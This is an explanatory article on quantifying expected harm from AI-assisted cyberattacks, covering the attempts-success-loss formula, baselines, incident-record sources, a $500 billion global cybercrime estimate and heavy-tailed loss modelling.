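# Estimating expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks with incident data and cyber-range tests

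## What an expected-harm estimate is and what evidence goes into it

An expected-harm estimate for AI-assisted cyberattacks is a figure, usually in dollars per year, for the average damage attackers would do with the help of a given AI model. Analysts compare it with the damage they would expect without that help and attribute the difference to the model. Developers and regulators can use the result when deciding whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. The estimates published so far are illustrative, because they combine a few measurements with much expert judgement and some numbers that researchers assumed because nobody had measured them.

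Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The weights are the model's learned parameters, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model on their own machines. Before Moonshot published them, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the model attack a simulated corporate network, as described in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The purpose of an expected-harm estimate is to work out how much more real damage to expect once the weights of such a model are public.

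The test result leaves most of that question open. The evaluators gave the model access to the network at the start, and the network had a deliberate path for an attacker to follow and no defenders. Even if the rate of one in ten carried over to real companies, we could not infer from it how many criminals would use Kimi K3, whom they would attack, or what a break-in would cost the victim. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's capabilities are only the source of a risk, and that capability tests often miss how attackers behave and how a capability leads to harm. Two models with identical scores can lead to very different amounts of damage if one stays inside the company that built it and anyone can download the other.

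### Attempts, success and loss

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the missing calculation in a simple form. They divide cyberattacks into pathways, each of which covers one kind of attack by one kind of attacker on one kind of target. For each pathway,

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average loss per success. E[H] is the expected harm of that pathway, and the sum over all pathways is the total. The baseline is the same sum with the values that would hold if attackers got no useful help from AI. Uplift is the change in N, P or h that AI help causes. Its effect in dollars is the AI case minus the baseline, added up over the pathways:

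extra expected harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Here the subscript 1 marks the values with AI and 0 the baseline.

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year on small firms in some region, that 5% succeed, and that a success costs the victim $200,000. An AI model might increase the number of attempts by letting the criminals automate the search for targets, raise the success rate by helping them past a step where they used to get stuck, or increase the loss by helping them find the files that a victim would pay most to recover.

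| Case | N | P | h | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million |
| AI raises attempts only | 1,500 | 5% | $200,000 | $15 million |
| AI raises success rate only | 1,000 | 8% | $200,000 | $16 million |
| AI raises loss only | 1,000 | 5% | $250,000 | $12.5 million |
| AI raises all three | 1,500 | 8% | $250,000 | $30 million |

The changes add $5 million, $6 million and $2.5 million when made one at a time, for a sum of $13.5 million. Together they add $20 million, because the additional attempts also succeed more often and cause larger losses when they do. An analyst who varies only one factor can therefore greatly understate the total. In their central calculation, Anterola and colleagues increase N on every pathway and P on some, but keep h fixed.

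Expected harm is an average, so very different risks can have the same expected harm. The $10 million baseline above comes from 50 moderate losses every year. A 1% yearly chance of a single $1 billion attack has the same expected value, but few regulators would treat the two risks alike. This is one reason Murray and colleagues aim to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes, which lets an analyst make statements such as "there is an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage".

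An expected-harm estimate also depends on the baseline against which added risk is measured. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, advise measuring the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in a common harm is far worse than a 5% rise in a rare one. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems that are already available, and if so, whose. When the Kimi K3 weights came out, criminals could already download GLM-5.2, which AISI and CAISI had considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. A baseline without AI would count help that criminals could already get from GLM-5.2 as part of Kimi K3's effect. But if the baseline includes every rival's model, each company could justify a reckless release by pointing to the others' reckless releases. The no-AI baseline is the more natural choice for estimating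 long-run harm from AI, but it does not isolate the effect of one additional release.

### What each kind of evidence can inform

Analysts fill in N, P and h from several kinds of evidence, and each covers only part of the formula.

Incident records, such as complaints to the police, breach notifications and insurance claims, describe attacks that took place. They are the main evidence for the baseline. They are most useful for estimating h, since victims often report what an attack cost them, and N × P, the number of successful attacks in a year. Analysts can rarely use them to estimate N and P separately, because failed attempts mostly go unreported. The records still contain little evidence about the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues judge reports of AI-related incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and add that reports about existing models are not necessarily informative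 about new ones.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the solver has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that even expert-level CTFs test specific skills in isolation. A CTF score is therefore evidence about only one part of P, the chance of succeeding at a single step, such as breaking into a web server. Turning the score into a probability takes expert judgement. Murray and colleagues ask specialists how likely a given group of attackers would be to succeed at a given step with a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They ask similar questions about N and h, but CTF tasks are much less directly related to those quantities.

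Cyber ranges come closer to a whole attack. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities, which experts arrange into attack chains, the ordered steps an attack needs. A range thus provides evidence on P across many consecutive steps. However, AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and they have no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. The completion rate therefore estimates the chance of success once the attacker is inside a network that nobody is actively defending. Suppose attackers gain entry in one attempt out of five. A model that finishes the range in one run out of ten would then succeed in one attempt out of fifty, before accounting for defenders. A range does not measure N or h. It may provide some evidence that attempts will take less human work, since evaluators estimate that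 the network in the Kimi K3 test would take a human expert about 20 hours, but it does not measure how many people would take advantage of that.

Actor tiers sort attackers by skill and resources. All three factors depend on an attacker's tier, though the tiers themselves supply no numbers. There are many amateurs and few state hacking units, and the two groups have different success rates without AI and different targets. Murray and colleagues use a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Anterola and colleagues adapted RAND's scale into their own, AT1 to AT5. The numbers on the two scales are not interchangeable, because RAND's classes describe attackers who try to steal the weights of AI models from the companies that own them, while the AT classes describe people who use AI tools against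 anyone else.

A risk indicator is a test result used as evidence for a quantity in the model. Examples include CTF scores, range results, and the results of uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without AI.

### Earlier uses in nuclear power and company security

The method is much older than the AI models it is now applied to. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to show the public that a serious reactor accident was very unlikely, but none had happened, so there was no record from which to calculate the frequency. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, MIT professor Norman Rasmussen proposed calculating the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures and combining them into an overall accident risk. The resulting report, WASH-1400, appeared in 1975. The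 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which examines both how likely an accident is and what its consequences would be.

The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an article by the agency's historian Tom Wellock, describes how critics attacked WASH-1400's calculations until the NRC appointed an outside committee in 1977. The committee praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and it faulted the executive summary for ignoring how uncertain the probabilities were. The NRC accepted these findings. In 1979 an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Risk assessment then slowly returned to favour. Breaking accidents down into chains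 of events had been useful even where limited data made the resulting probabilities unreliable.

Company security teams arrived at a similar structure for ordinary business purposes. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) counts Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) among the most established quantitative frameworks in the field. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, the standard that sets out FAIR's terms, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. It splits the frequency into how often attackers act against an asset and the probability that such an act leads to a loss. These correspond to N and P, and FAIR's "loss magnitude" to h. The standard also defines the probability that an act leads to a loss as the probability that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defence, which makes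 it convenient to represent AI help as an increase in the attacker's capability.

FAIR needs adapting, though, because it measures loss to one organisation, while an estimate for an AI model has to cover everyone whom attackers might harm. In *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Wang, Neil and Fenton found two further weaknesses. FAIR's standard calculation describes each input with a simple triangular distribution, which fits badly where a few extreme values matter a great deal. It also simplifies the interaction between attackers and defenders. Reactor engineers mostly did not have this second problem, because equipment does not adapt to repairs the way attackers adapt to defences.

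### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied this tradition to decisions about AI models. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers additional safeguards, such as the ability to carry out a network intrusion from start to finish. A risk threshold is a level of harm, or of the probability of a given harm, that a company or regulator treats as unacceptable. Their example for cybercrime is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Aviation has long had risk thresholds. The US regulator's figure for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour.

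The argument for risk thresholds starts from harm, because that is what society cares about. Capabilities are a proxy for harm, and a company can easily set its capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons at levels that imply quite different amounts of danger. Risk thresholds can use the same units for both. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for managers to decide, after seeing an estimate, that it was acceptable all along.

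The main objection is that the estimates are not good enough. There is little incident data, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A strict limit on estimated harm would also reward a company for producing a low estimate, which is not hard to do with this much uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate steps so that no single person controls the total, but they accept that such measures do not make the estimates reliable. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Companies would use the harm estimate before any particular model is considered for release, and evaluators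 would then use a repeatable test to check whether a model has crossed the capability threshold.

Expected harm is one way to express a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators more commonly set separate limits for different severities, at least for deaths. Anterola and colleagues choose expected harm because it lets them convert several AI companies' differently worded thresholds into one unit.

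### The six steps

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, set out an order of work for producing such an estimate:

1. Define the scenarios. Analysts choose combinations of attacker, target and type of attack that represent a large part of the risk. For cyberattacks, a companion study settled on nine.
2. Break each scenario into quantities. N becomes the number of attackers times the attempts that each makes per year, and P becomes a series of steps, each with its own chance of success.
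3. Estimate the baseline from historical rates and case studies, and have specialists review it.
4. Select risk indicators. The team relied on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to run on many models.
5. Estimate the uplift. Experts state what value each quantity would take if attackers had a model with a given level of performance on the indicator.
6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws values at random from the range that the experts gave for each quantity, multiplies them through, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of annual harm.

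Only the fourth step directly measures an AI model. The third step uses records where they exist and judgement where they don't. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one person. The fifth step relies entirely on judgement. Anterola and colleagues use the same structure but do not yet have expert estimates for most of their inputs, and they describe all their parameter values as priors chosen for illustration.

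Murray and colleagues concede that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate such models properly. They still argue for numerical estimates because people can notice when a number turns out wrong. If a model implies that damage will be ten times the baseline and yearly losses barely change, its builders know they have to find the mistake.

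## Estimating present harm from incident records

To estimate how much damage AI adds, analysts first need to know how much damage attackers already do. They can draw on complaints to the police, surveys of possible victims, datasets of known breaches, tracking of ransom payments, and insurance claims, though each leaves out a different part of the damage.

| Record | Who reports | What is missing | What it informs |
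|---|---|---|---|
| Police complaints | Victims who decide to file | Most victims; most clean-up costs | N × P for reported crimes; the stolen-money part of h |
| Victim surveys | A random sample of firms or adults | Attacks nobody noticed; rare, very large losses | N × P and h; a little about N |
| Breach datasets | Investigators, partner organisations, volunteers | Undisclosed breaches; often the loss | How successful attacks divide among types |
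| Ransom payment tracking | Analysts who follow money to criminals' wallets | Unidentified wallets; victims who refused to pay; clean-up costs | The ransom part of h; total ransoms paid |
| Insurance claims | Insured firms with a large enough loss | Uninsured victims; small losses | h; successful attacks per insured firm |

### Complaints to the police

Victims of online crime in the United States can file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and the FBI publishes the totals every year. The 2024 totals were 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound on the real harm. The 2025 totals were 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

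Little of the money reported lost to internet crime in 2025 went to people who broke into computer networks. The FBI attributes 85% of the losses to cyber-enabled fraud, such as fake investment schemes. About $518 million, or 2.5%, came from the five crime types it groups as cyber threats: ransomware, data breaches, malware, networks of hijacked computers, and the theft of phone numbers by deceiving phone companies. But the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so some hacking is counted under other headings. For example, criminals often break into an email account before they trick a firm into a wire transfer. The FBI's tables therefore don't provide a baseline for network intrusions.

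Ransomware shows how far recorded losses can fall below actual losses. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 with losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. That amount normally leaves out lost business, wages, files, equipment and outside help. Some victims report no loss amount, and the figures exclude those who reported directly to an FBI field office. The FBI describes the result as "artificially low". The $9,000 average is close to useless as an estimate of h for a ransomware pathway, because downtime and recovery can cost a victim far more than the ransom.

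The FBI gives an average loss of $20,699 per complaint for 2025, but many people who complain have lost nothing. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that only around 256,000 of the 2024 complaints involved a loss of money. Dividing the $16.6 billion in losses reported that year by this number gives about $65,000 per loss, while dividing by all complaints gives $19,000. The formula uses the loss per successful attack, so the lower figure would understate h more than threefold.

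Reported losses can also be too high, because victims may get some money back after they file. In 2025, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds intervened 3,900 times and got $679 million frozen out of $1.16 billion in attempted theft. The frozen amount equals about 3% of all reported losses, so recoveries through this team change the total very little.

Under-reporting matters much more. The head of IC3 said that complaints represented only 10% to 12% of US victims in 2016, though the basis for this is unclear. The UK's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate at about 14%. Lukosiute and colleagues show what follows if an analyst takes 10% at face value, multiplies the 2024 losses by ten, and multiplies again by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to US GDP:

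$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion

With a reporting rate of 90%, which they consider extreme, the estimate is about $70 billion. They suspect the tenfold correction is too large, because victims with big losses are more likely to report them. The Consumer Federation of America used a smaller correction for the United States alone and estimated losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, roughly seven times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

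The same global calculation with the 2025 losses gives $793 billion, $162 billion more than a year earlier. We cannot tell from complaint data alone how much of that increase comes from more crime and how much from greater willingness to report it.

### Surveys, breach datasets, payments and claims

Surveying a random sample about attacks avoids the reporting problem. The UK government questioned 2,180 businesses with employees for its 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey. Of these, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and 16% of that group had suffered some harm, such as stolen money or lost access to files.

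Serious losses are rare, so the average loss in a survey often depends on a handful of answers. In an Australian survey of cybercrime, the average losses after recoveries were based on only 40 respondents. Respondents also interpret "cost" differently, and nobody checks their answers.

Breach datasets contain more detail about how attacks happened. Verizon, a US telecoms company, publishes a yearly Data Breach Investigations Report using cases from its own investigators and from partner organisations. The cases follow a common vocabulary called VERIS, which has fields for who attacked, what they did, which systems they hit and what the effect was. Volunteers apply the same coding to incidents from public sources in the separate VERIS Community Database. Analysts can use such data to estimate what share of successful attacks used each pathway, such as stolen passwords or software flaws. The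 datasets are poorer evidence of how many attacks there are, because the number of cases depends on who contributes. Many entries also have no loss figure.

Databases that do record losses tend to overstate the typical loss. As Lukosiute and colleagues point out, these databases mostly contain incidents that made the news or that victims had to disclose by law. Small firms typically lose less, so an average from such a database could badly inflate h on a pathway where amateurs attack small businesses.

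Ransomware gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, and many cryptocurrency transactions are public. Companies such as Chainalysis identify criminals' wallets and add up the money that flows in, including payments that victims never report. However, the total covers only the wallets that analysts have found. It also measures only what the gangs received, so it leaves out the losses of a hospital that refuses to pay and spends weeks restoring its systems.

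Insurers examine claims before they pay, so claims can provide some of the more reliable figures for h. Insurers also know how many firms they cover, and dividing a year's claims by the number of policies gives the yearly chance that an insured firm suffers a loss large enough to claim. But insured firms may be unrepresentative, since an insurer can demand certain security measures before it sells a policy. Claims data also leave out losses below the deductible, and most of the data are private.

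### The missing denominator

Incident records contain few failed attempts, so analysts who know N × P still need another source for N or P. Their choice can greatly change the estimated effect of AI.

In the earlier example of ransomware against small firms, 50 successful attacks a year at $200,000 each give a baseline harm of $10 million. All the following pairs of N and P fit that baseline equally well. The last two columns show what happens if AI raises the success rate by one percentage point, or leads to 500 more attempts at the same success rate.

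| Attempts (N) | Success rate (P) | Baseline harm | Extra harm if P rises by one point | Extra harm from 500 more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | $10 million | $0.4 million | $25 million |
| 1,000 | 5% | $10 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | $10 million | $20 million | $0.5 million |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | $10 million | $200 million | $0.05 million |

The records are the same in every row, but the estimated effect of a one-point rise in P varies across the rows by a factor of 500. The effect of additional attempts varies by the same factor in the opposite direction.

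An analyst can partly avoid this problem by expressing uplift as a ratio, because doubling either N or P adds $10 million in every row. The split between N and P still limits how far P can rise. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so AI could raise P at most fourfold in the first row and 2,000-fold in the last. Ratios also do not help when experts give probabilities for separate steps of an attack, as in the method of Murray, Barrett and colleagues, because the product of those probabilities is a value of P, which needs a matching N.

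The definition of an attempt also has to stay fixed. A gang that sends one phishing email to each of 10,000 firms can be counted as making one attempt or 10,000, and P will be thousands of times larger if it counts as one. Either definition is acceptable if the estimate of AI's effect uses the same one.

Surveys give a rough idea of N, since firms also report attacks that did no harm. From the UK answers about frequency, Lukosiute and colleagues calculate an average of about 20 attacks a year among the firms that noticed any. Among 100 firms, 43 would notice about 860 attacks between them, and seven would suffer harm. If each of those seven suffered one harmful attack, the success rate would be about 0.8%. This rate isn't P for any particular pathway, because it mixes all kinds of attack and leaves out both those that an email filter blocked before anybody saw them and those that succeeded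 without anyone noticing.

### The $500 billion estimate

An estimate for an AI model that people can use anywhere needs a global baseline. Published figures for global cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. At the high end, *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) repeats a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025 by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. Lukosiute and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI sought a more defensible number and reviewed 27 estimates. Only seven came directly from the original sources, and the other 20 were the team's own rough calculations from other people's data.

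Lukosiute and colleagues' review of a 2018 RAND report helps explain where estimates in the trillions of dollars come from. RAND built three models, which produced total costs of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what the world would lose if attackers hit everything exposed, without accounting for the probability of an attack. The second counts all assets as exposed, and RAND gives a cornfield as an example. For the third, the researchers took about 900 recorded incidents, calculated the share of revenue each victim lost, and applied those shares to whole industries. This treats every firm as though it had suffered an incident bad enough to enter a database. Lukosiute and colleagues regard the results as theoretical maximum exposures and note that RAND did not set out to measure actual losses.

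Their own estimate has three parts.

| Part | Evidence | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and public bodies: thefts and response costs | UK survey of businesses | $726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 | $176 billion, rounded to $200 billion |
| Individuals: money lost | US survey of about 10,000 adults | $49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 | $207 billion, rounded to $200 billion |
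| Defence spending | Three market research firms | About $200 billion ÷ 2 | $100 billion |

The business calculation starts from the average cost of a firm's worst incident, which was £8,260 among firms that suffered harm. Averaged over all firms, harmed or not, this is about $726 per firm. The factor of 3 allows for a firm's other incidents in the same year. The UK has about 1.4 million businesses with employees. The factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, which the cost figures leave out, and 32 is the ratio of world GDP to UK GDP.

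Lukosiute and colleagues make clear that the factor of 3 is a guess. If the worst incident accounted for all of a firm's losses, the factor would be 1 and the result would fall to about $59 billion. If all 20 attacks in a year were as costly as the worst, it would rise to about $1.2 trillion. They choose a value near the bottom of this range because a firm's worst incident probably accounts for much of its yearly loss. They also warn that fewer than 80 large businesses supplied cost figures. Some UK companies have more than 100,000 employees, and including or missing one could change the average considerably. The UK government also cautions against extrapolating from the survey's cost data.

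The global estimate for individuals uses a survey that Breen and colleagues conducted in summer 2020. It covered six crimes, including bank card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. The average loss was $49 per adult, counting the great majority who lost nothing. About $38 of that came from bank and card fraud, which 1.08% of respondents had suffered. In a sample of 10,000, that is roughly 108 people, so a large part of the global estimate for individuals depends on what those people said they had lost.

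The calculation then adjusts for inflation (1.25) and for crimes that the survey did not cover. The second adjustment is the least reliable. Breen and colleagues used FBI complaints to estimate that their six crimes made up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals. According to one passage in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, the share had dropped to 14% by 2024, after rapid growth in cryptocurrency investment fraud, but according to another, the 2024 data give a share similar to the original. The list of inputs contains 14%, but the formula divides by 30%. Using 14% would give about $444 billion and raise the overall total to nearly $750 billion. Even with 30%, the formula's inputs give $207 billion, not the stated $240 billion.

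The defence figure comes from estimates of 2024 cybersecurity spending by Gartner ($193 billion), IDC ($244.4 billion) and Forrester ($154.6 billion), whose full methods are not public. Some of this money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes. Lukosiute and colleagues do not know how much, so they assume half.

Anterola and colleagues put the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Each of their three sources covers a different part of the total, so the sources cannot confirm one another. They call the sources triangulated, though that term usually means measuring the same thing in several ways. The FBI complaints offer a loose check. The survey-based parts imply that criminals take about $275 billion, which falls within the $70 billion to $631 billion range from the complaints, but an estimate wrong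 by a factor of two would also fall within that range.

The total covers money that criminals took, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on prevention. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations, harm to national security and the distress of victims. The definition of cybercrime behind it includes state espionage, but only the response costs would count, and only if the victim noticed the intrusion. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, which US agencies attribute to China, the intruders kept access to some networks for up to five years.

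The $500 billion estimate also includes a great deal of fraud that involves no hacking. Lukosiute and colleagues include it partly because criminals commit fraud with data stolen in breaches, so some of the harm from hacking shows up as fraud against individuals. Police forces also worry about AI-enabled fraud in its own right. Including fraud is reasonable for an estimate of all cybercrime, but an analyst who models only network intrusions should not start from $500 billion.

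### Using the figure as a baseline

Anterola and colleagues use this figure as their global baseline without AI, though they call it an order-of-magnitude anchor. Even if the total is right, two features of the figure make it awkward to use as a baseline.

The $500 billion total includes $100 billion of defence spending, such as firms' yearly payments for antivirus software, which they make regardless of the number of attacks. If an analyst divides the whole $500 billion among pathways and assumes that AI raises the number of attacks by 20%, the extra harm is $100 billion. Of that, $20 billion is additional security spending that has no basis in the calculation. Without defence spending, the baseline is $400 billion and the extra harm is $80 billion. Attacks would have to increase by 25% for the extra harm to reach $100 billion.

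Security spending is a real cost of crime, and firms might well spend more if AI made attackers more dangerous. But spending can rise while successful attacks fall, because better defences lower P. It therefore makes more sense to estimate spending separately than to scale it with the number of attacks.

The other difficulty is that attackers already use AI. The UK survey and the spending figures describe conditions around 2024, when criminals had access to capable language models. Breen and colleagues ran their survey in 2020, before such tools were widely available, but scaling its results to 2024 introduces some later conditions. Lukosiute and colleagues present their total as the scale of cybercrime today, so it can serve as a baseline without AI only if AI's contribution so far is negligible.

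The size of the resulting error depends on how an analyst uses the $500 billion figure. Suppose AI already accounts for $25 billion of it, so the true baseline is $475 billion. If better models later push the total to $570 billion, AI is responsible for $95 billion. An analyst who subtracts $500 billion from the new total gets $70 billion, which is about a quarter too low. An analyst who correctly expects AI to add 20% to the baseline, but takes the baseline to be $500 billion, gets $100 billion, which is about 5% too high.

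Nobody has measured how much of the present harm from cybercrime is due to AI. In 2025 the FBI tagged 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The tag covers any complaint that mentions AI, which could include one from someone who lost money on a fake AI investment. It misses victims who never realised that AI had written the messages they received. Even where a criminal used AI, the fraud might have worked without it.

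Analysts can instead build the baseline from older cases. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, define the baseline for their nine scenarios as attacks with little or no use of AI, and estimate it from threat intelligence and historical case studies. This keeps AI's effects out of the baseline to the extent that the cases date from before criminals adopted AI widely. But older cases also miss changes unrelated to AI, such as the growth in cryptocurrency investment fraud since 2020, and correcting for those changes with recent data may bring AI's effects back in.

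For now, this contamination is probably a small error next to an interval that runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but it will grow as analysts replace old data with new. They will not be able to correct it by watching the totals, because losses reported to the FBI have risen by more than 20% every year since 2021, and an AI effect of that size could easily go unnoticed among the other causes of growth. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect incremental increases from AI directly.

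### What reporting duties may add

Some victims are now legally required to report incidents. Since December 2023, US securities rules have required most listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report ransom payments.

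These duties should improve estimates of N × P in the sectors they cover, and the Australian reports could improve estimates of the ransom part of h. They may also help analysts estimate the reporting rate, which caused much of the uncertainty in the FBI-based estimate. If hospitals reported 200 ransomware attacks to a regulator under a legal duty, and 30 of those also appeared in police complaints, the police data would cover about 15% of such attacks. Analysts could then correct for under-reporting sector by sector instead of applying one guess to every crime. They would need access to both sets of reports, and authorities keep many of them confidential.

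The reporting duties will help less with estimating the total number of attempted attacks, because they apply only to serious incidents, although NIS2 also lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. New duties can also distort trends, because the number of recorded attacks jumps when reporting becomes compulsory, even if attackers' behaviour stays the same. An analyst comparing the years before and after could mistake that jump for an effect of AI.

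## Estimating the size of rare, very large attacks

Incident records contain many ordinary losses and very few enormous ones. The enormous ones can account for most of the total loss, so an analyst who relies on the records alone may badly misjudge h, the average loss per successful attack. To estimate how likely a billion-dollar attack is, and how AI might change that likelihood, analysts have to extrapolate from smaller losses or model the attack.

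### Why the average loss is unstable

According to Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), the median loss from a publicly reported incident between 2015 and 2024 was $603,000. The 95th percentile was $32 million and the mean was $14 million, 23 times the median. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed, meaning that most losses are small and a few very large ones account for much of the total.

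In a hypothetical record of 100 incidents, 99 victims lose $600,000 each and one loses $1 billion, so the average loss is $10.6 million. If the $1 billion loss had happened a month after the record ended, the average would have been $600,000. Recording more incidents improves the estimate only slowly. If losses follow the lognormal curve described below, the top 1% of incidents account for more than half of all losses, and the average of 1,000 recorded losses still has a standard error of nearly 60%.

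An analyst who wants the chance of a loss above $1 billion can fit a curve to the known figures and read off its tail. Two common choices are the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, and the power law, in which each tenfold increase in the loss divides its probability by the same factor. Both can match Cyentia's median and 95th percentile exactly:

Lognormal: P(loss > x) = 1 − Φ(ln(x / $603,000) / 2.41)

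Power law: P(loss > x) = 0.05 × ($32 million / x)^0.58

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and the power law applies to losses above about $180,000. The two curves match at the median and the 95th percentile, then diverge above the 95th.

| Loss above | Lognormal | Power law | Power law ÷ lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.7% | 2.6% | 1.5 |
| $1 billion | 0.11% | 0.68% | 6 |
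| $10 billion | 0.003% | 0.18% | about 60 |

The recorded mean provides little evidence about which curve is better. The lognormal implies a mean of about $11 million. The power law with this exponent has an infinite mean, so the analyst has to assume a maximum loss. Capping losses at $1 billion gives a mean of $16 million, and capping them at $10 billion gives $42 million. Cyentia's recorded mean of $14 million is close to both the lognormal mean and the power-law mean with the $1 billion cap.

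Both curves probably exaggerate the danger of a typical incident. Cyentia Institute counts about 3,000 significant incidents a quarter, or 12,000 a year. If losses from all of them followed the lognormal curve, about 13 incidents a year would cost more than $1 billion, compared with about 80 under the power law. Far fewer appear in public sources, probably because expensive cases are overrepresented in Cyentia's loss figures, as they are in other public databases.

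Insurance data support this explanation. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that only 0.7% of claims from firms with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million. In Cyentia's data, 5% of recorded losses exceeded $9.1 million even at much smaller firms, with revenue below $100 million. The two datasets don't count the same costs, but the gap is large enough that an analyst shouldn't apply Cyentia's loss curve to every incident.

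The type of victim matters as much as the choice of curve. Cyentia Institute estimates a median loss of $2.2 million and a 95th percentile of $266.2 million for firms with more than $10 billion in revenue. A lognormal fitted to those figures gives a 1.8% chance of a loss above $1 billion. The same method gives about 0.003% for firms with less than $100 million in revenue. Analysts should therefore fit a separate curve for each pathway, even though each curve will be based on fewer cases.

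Fitting a curve to losses at single firms also misses attacks that hit thousands of firms at once. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, describe insurers' fear of a "cyber hurricane" in which a large share of their customers would file claims at the same time. They propose separate stress scenarios for such events, including an attack on a cloud provider.

### The chance of exceeding a given loss

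Since expected harm is only an average, an analyst also needs the chance of a very large loss. Let λ be the number of successful attacks per year (N × P), and let S(x) be the share of them that cause a loss above x. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is

1 − e^(−λ × S(x))

The two invented pathways below have the same expected harm. In one, criminals extort many small firms. In the other, someone very rarely releases a worm, malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer.

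| | Ransomware on small firms | Worm |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year | 5,000 | 0.02 |
| Average loss | $200,000 | $50 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of one loss above $10 billion in a year | practically zero | about 2% |
| The same chance if AI doubles successful attacks | practically zero | about 4% |

Doubling the number of successful attacks adds $1 billion of expected harm to either pathway, but it makes a catastrophe more likely only in the worm pathway. The worm's expected harm is also much harder to estimate from records. A ten-year record would contain no worm 82% of the time, and an analyst who averaged the recorded losses would estimate the expected harm at zero. With one or more worms in the record, the average would be $5 billion a year or more, which is at least five times too high.

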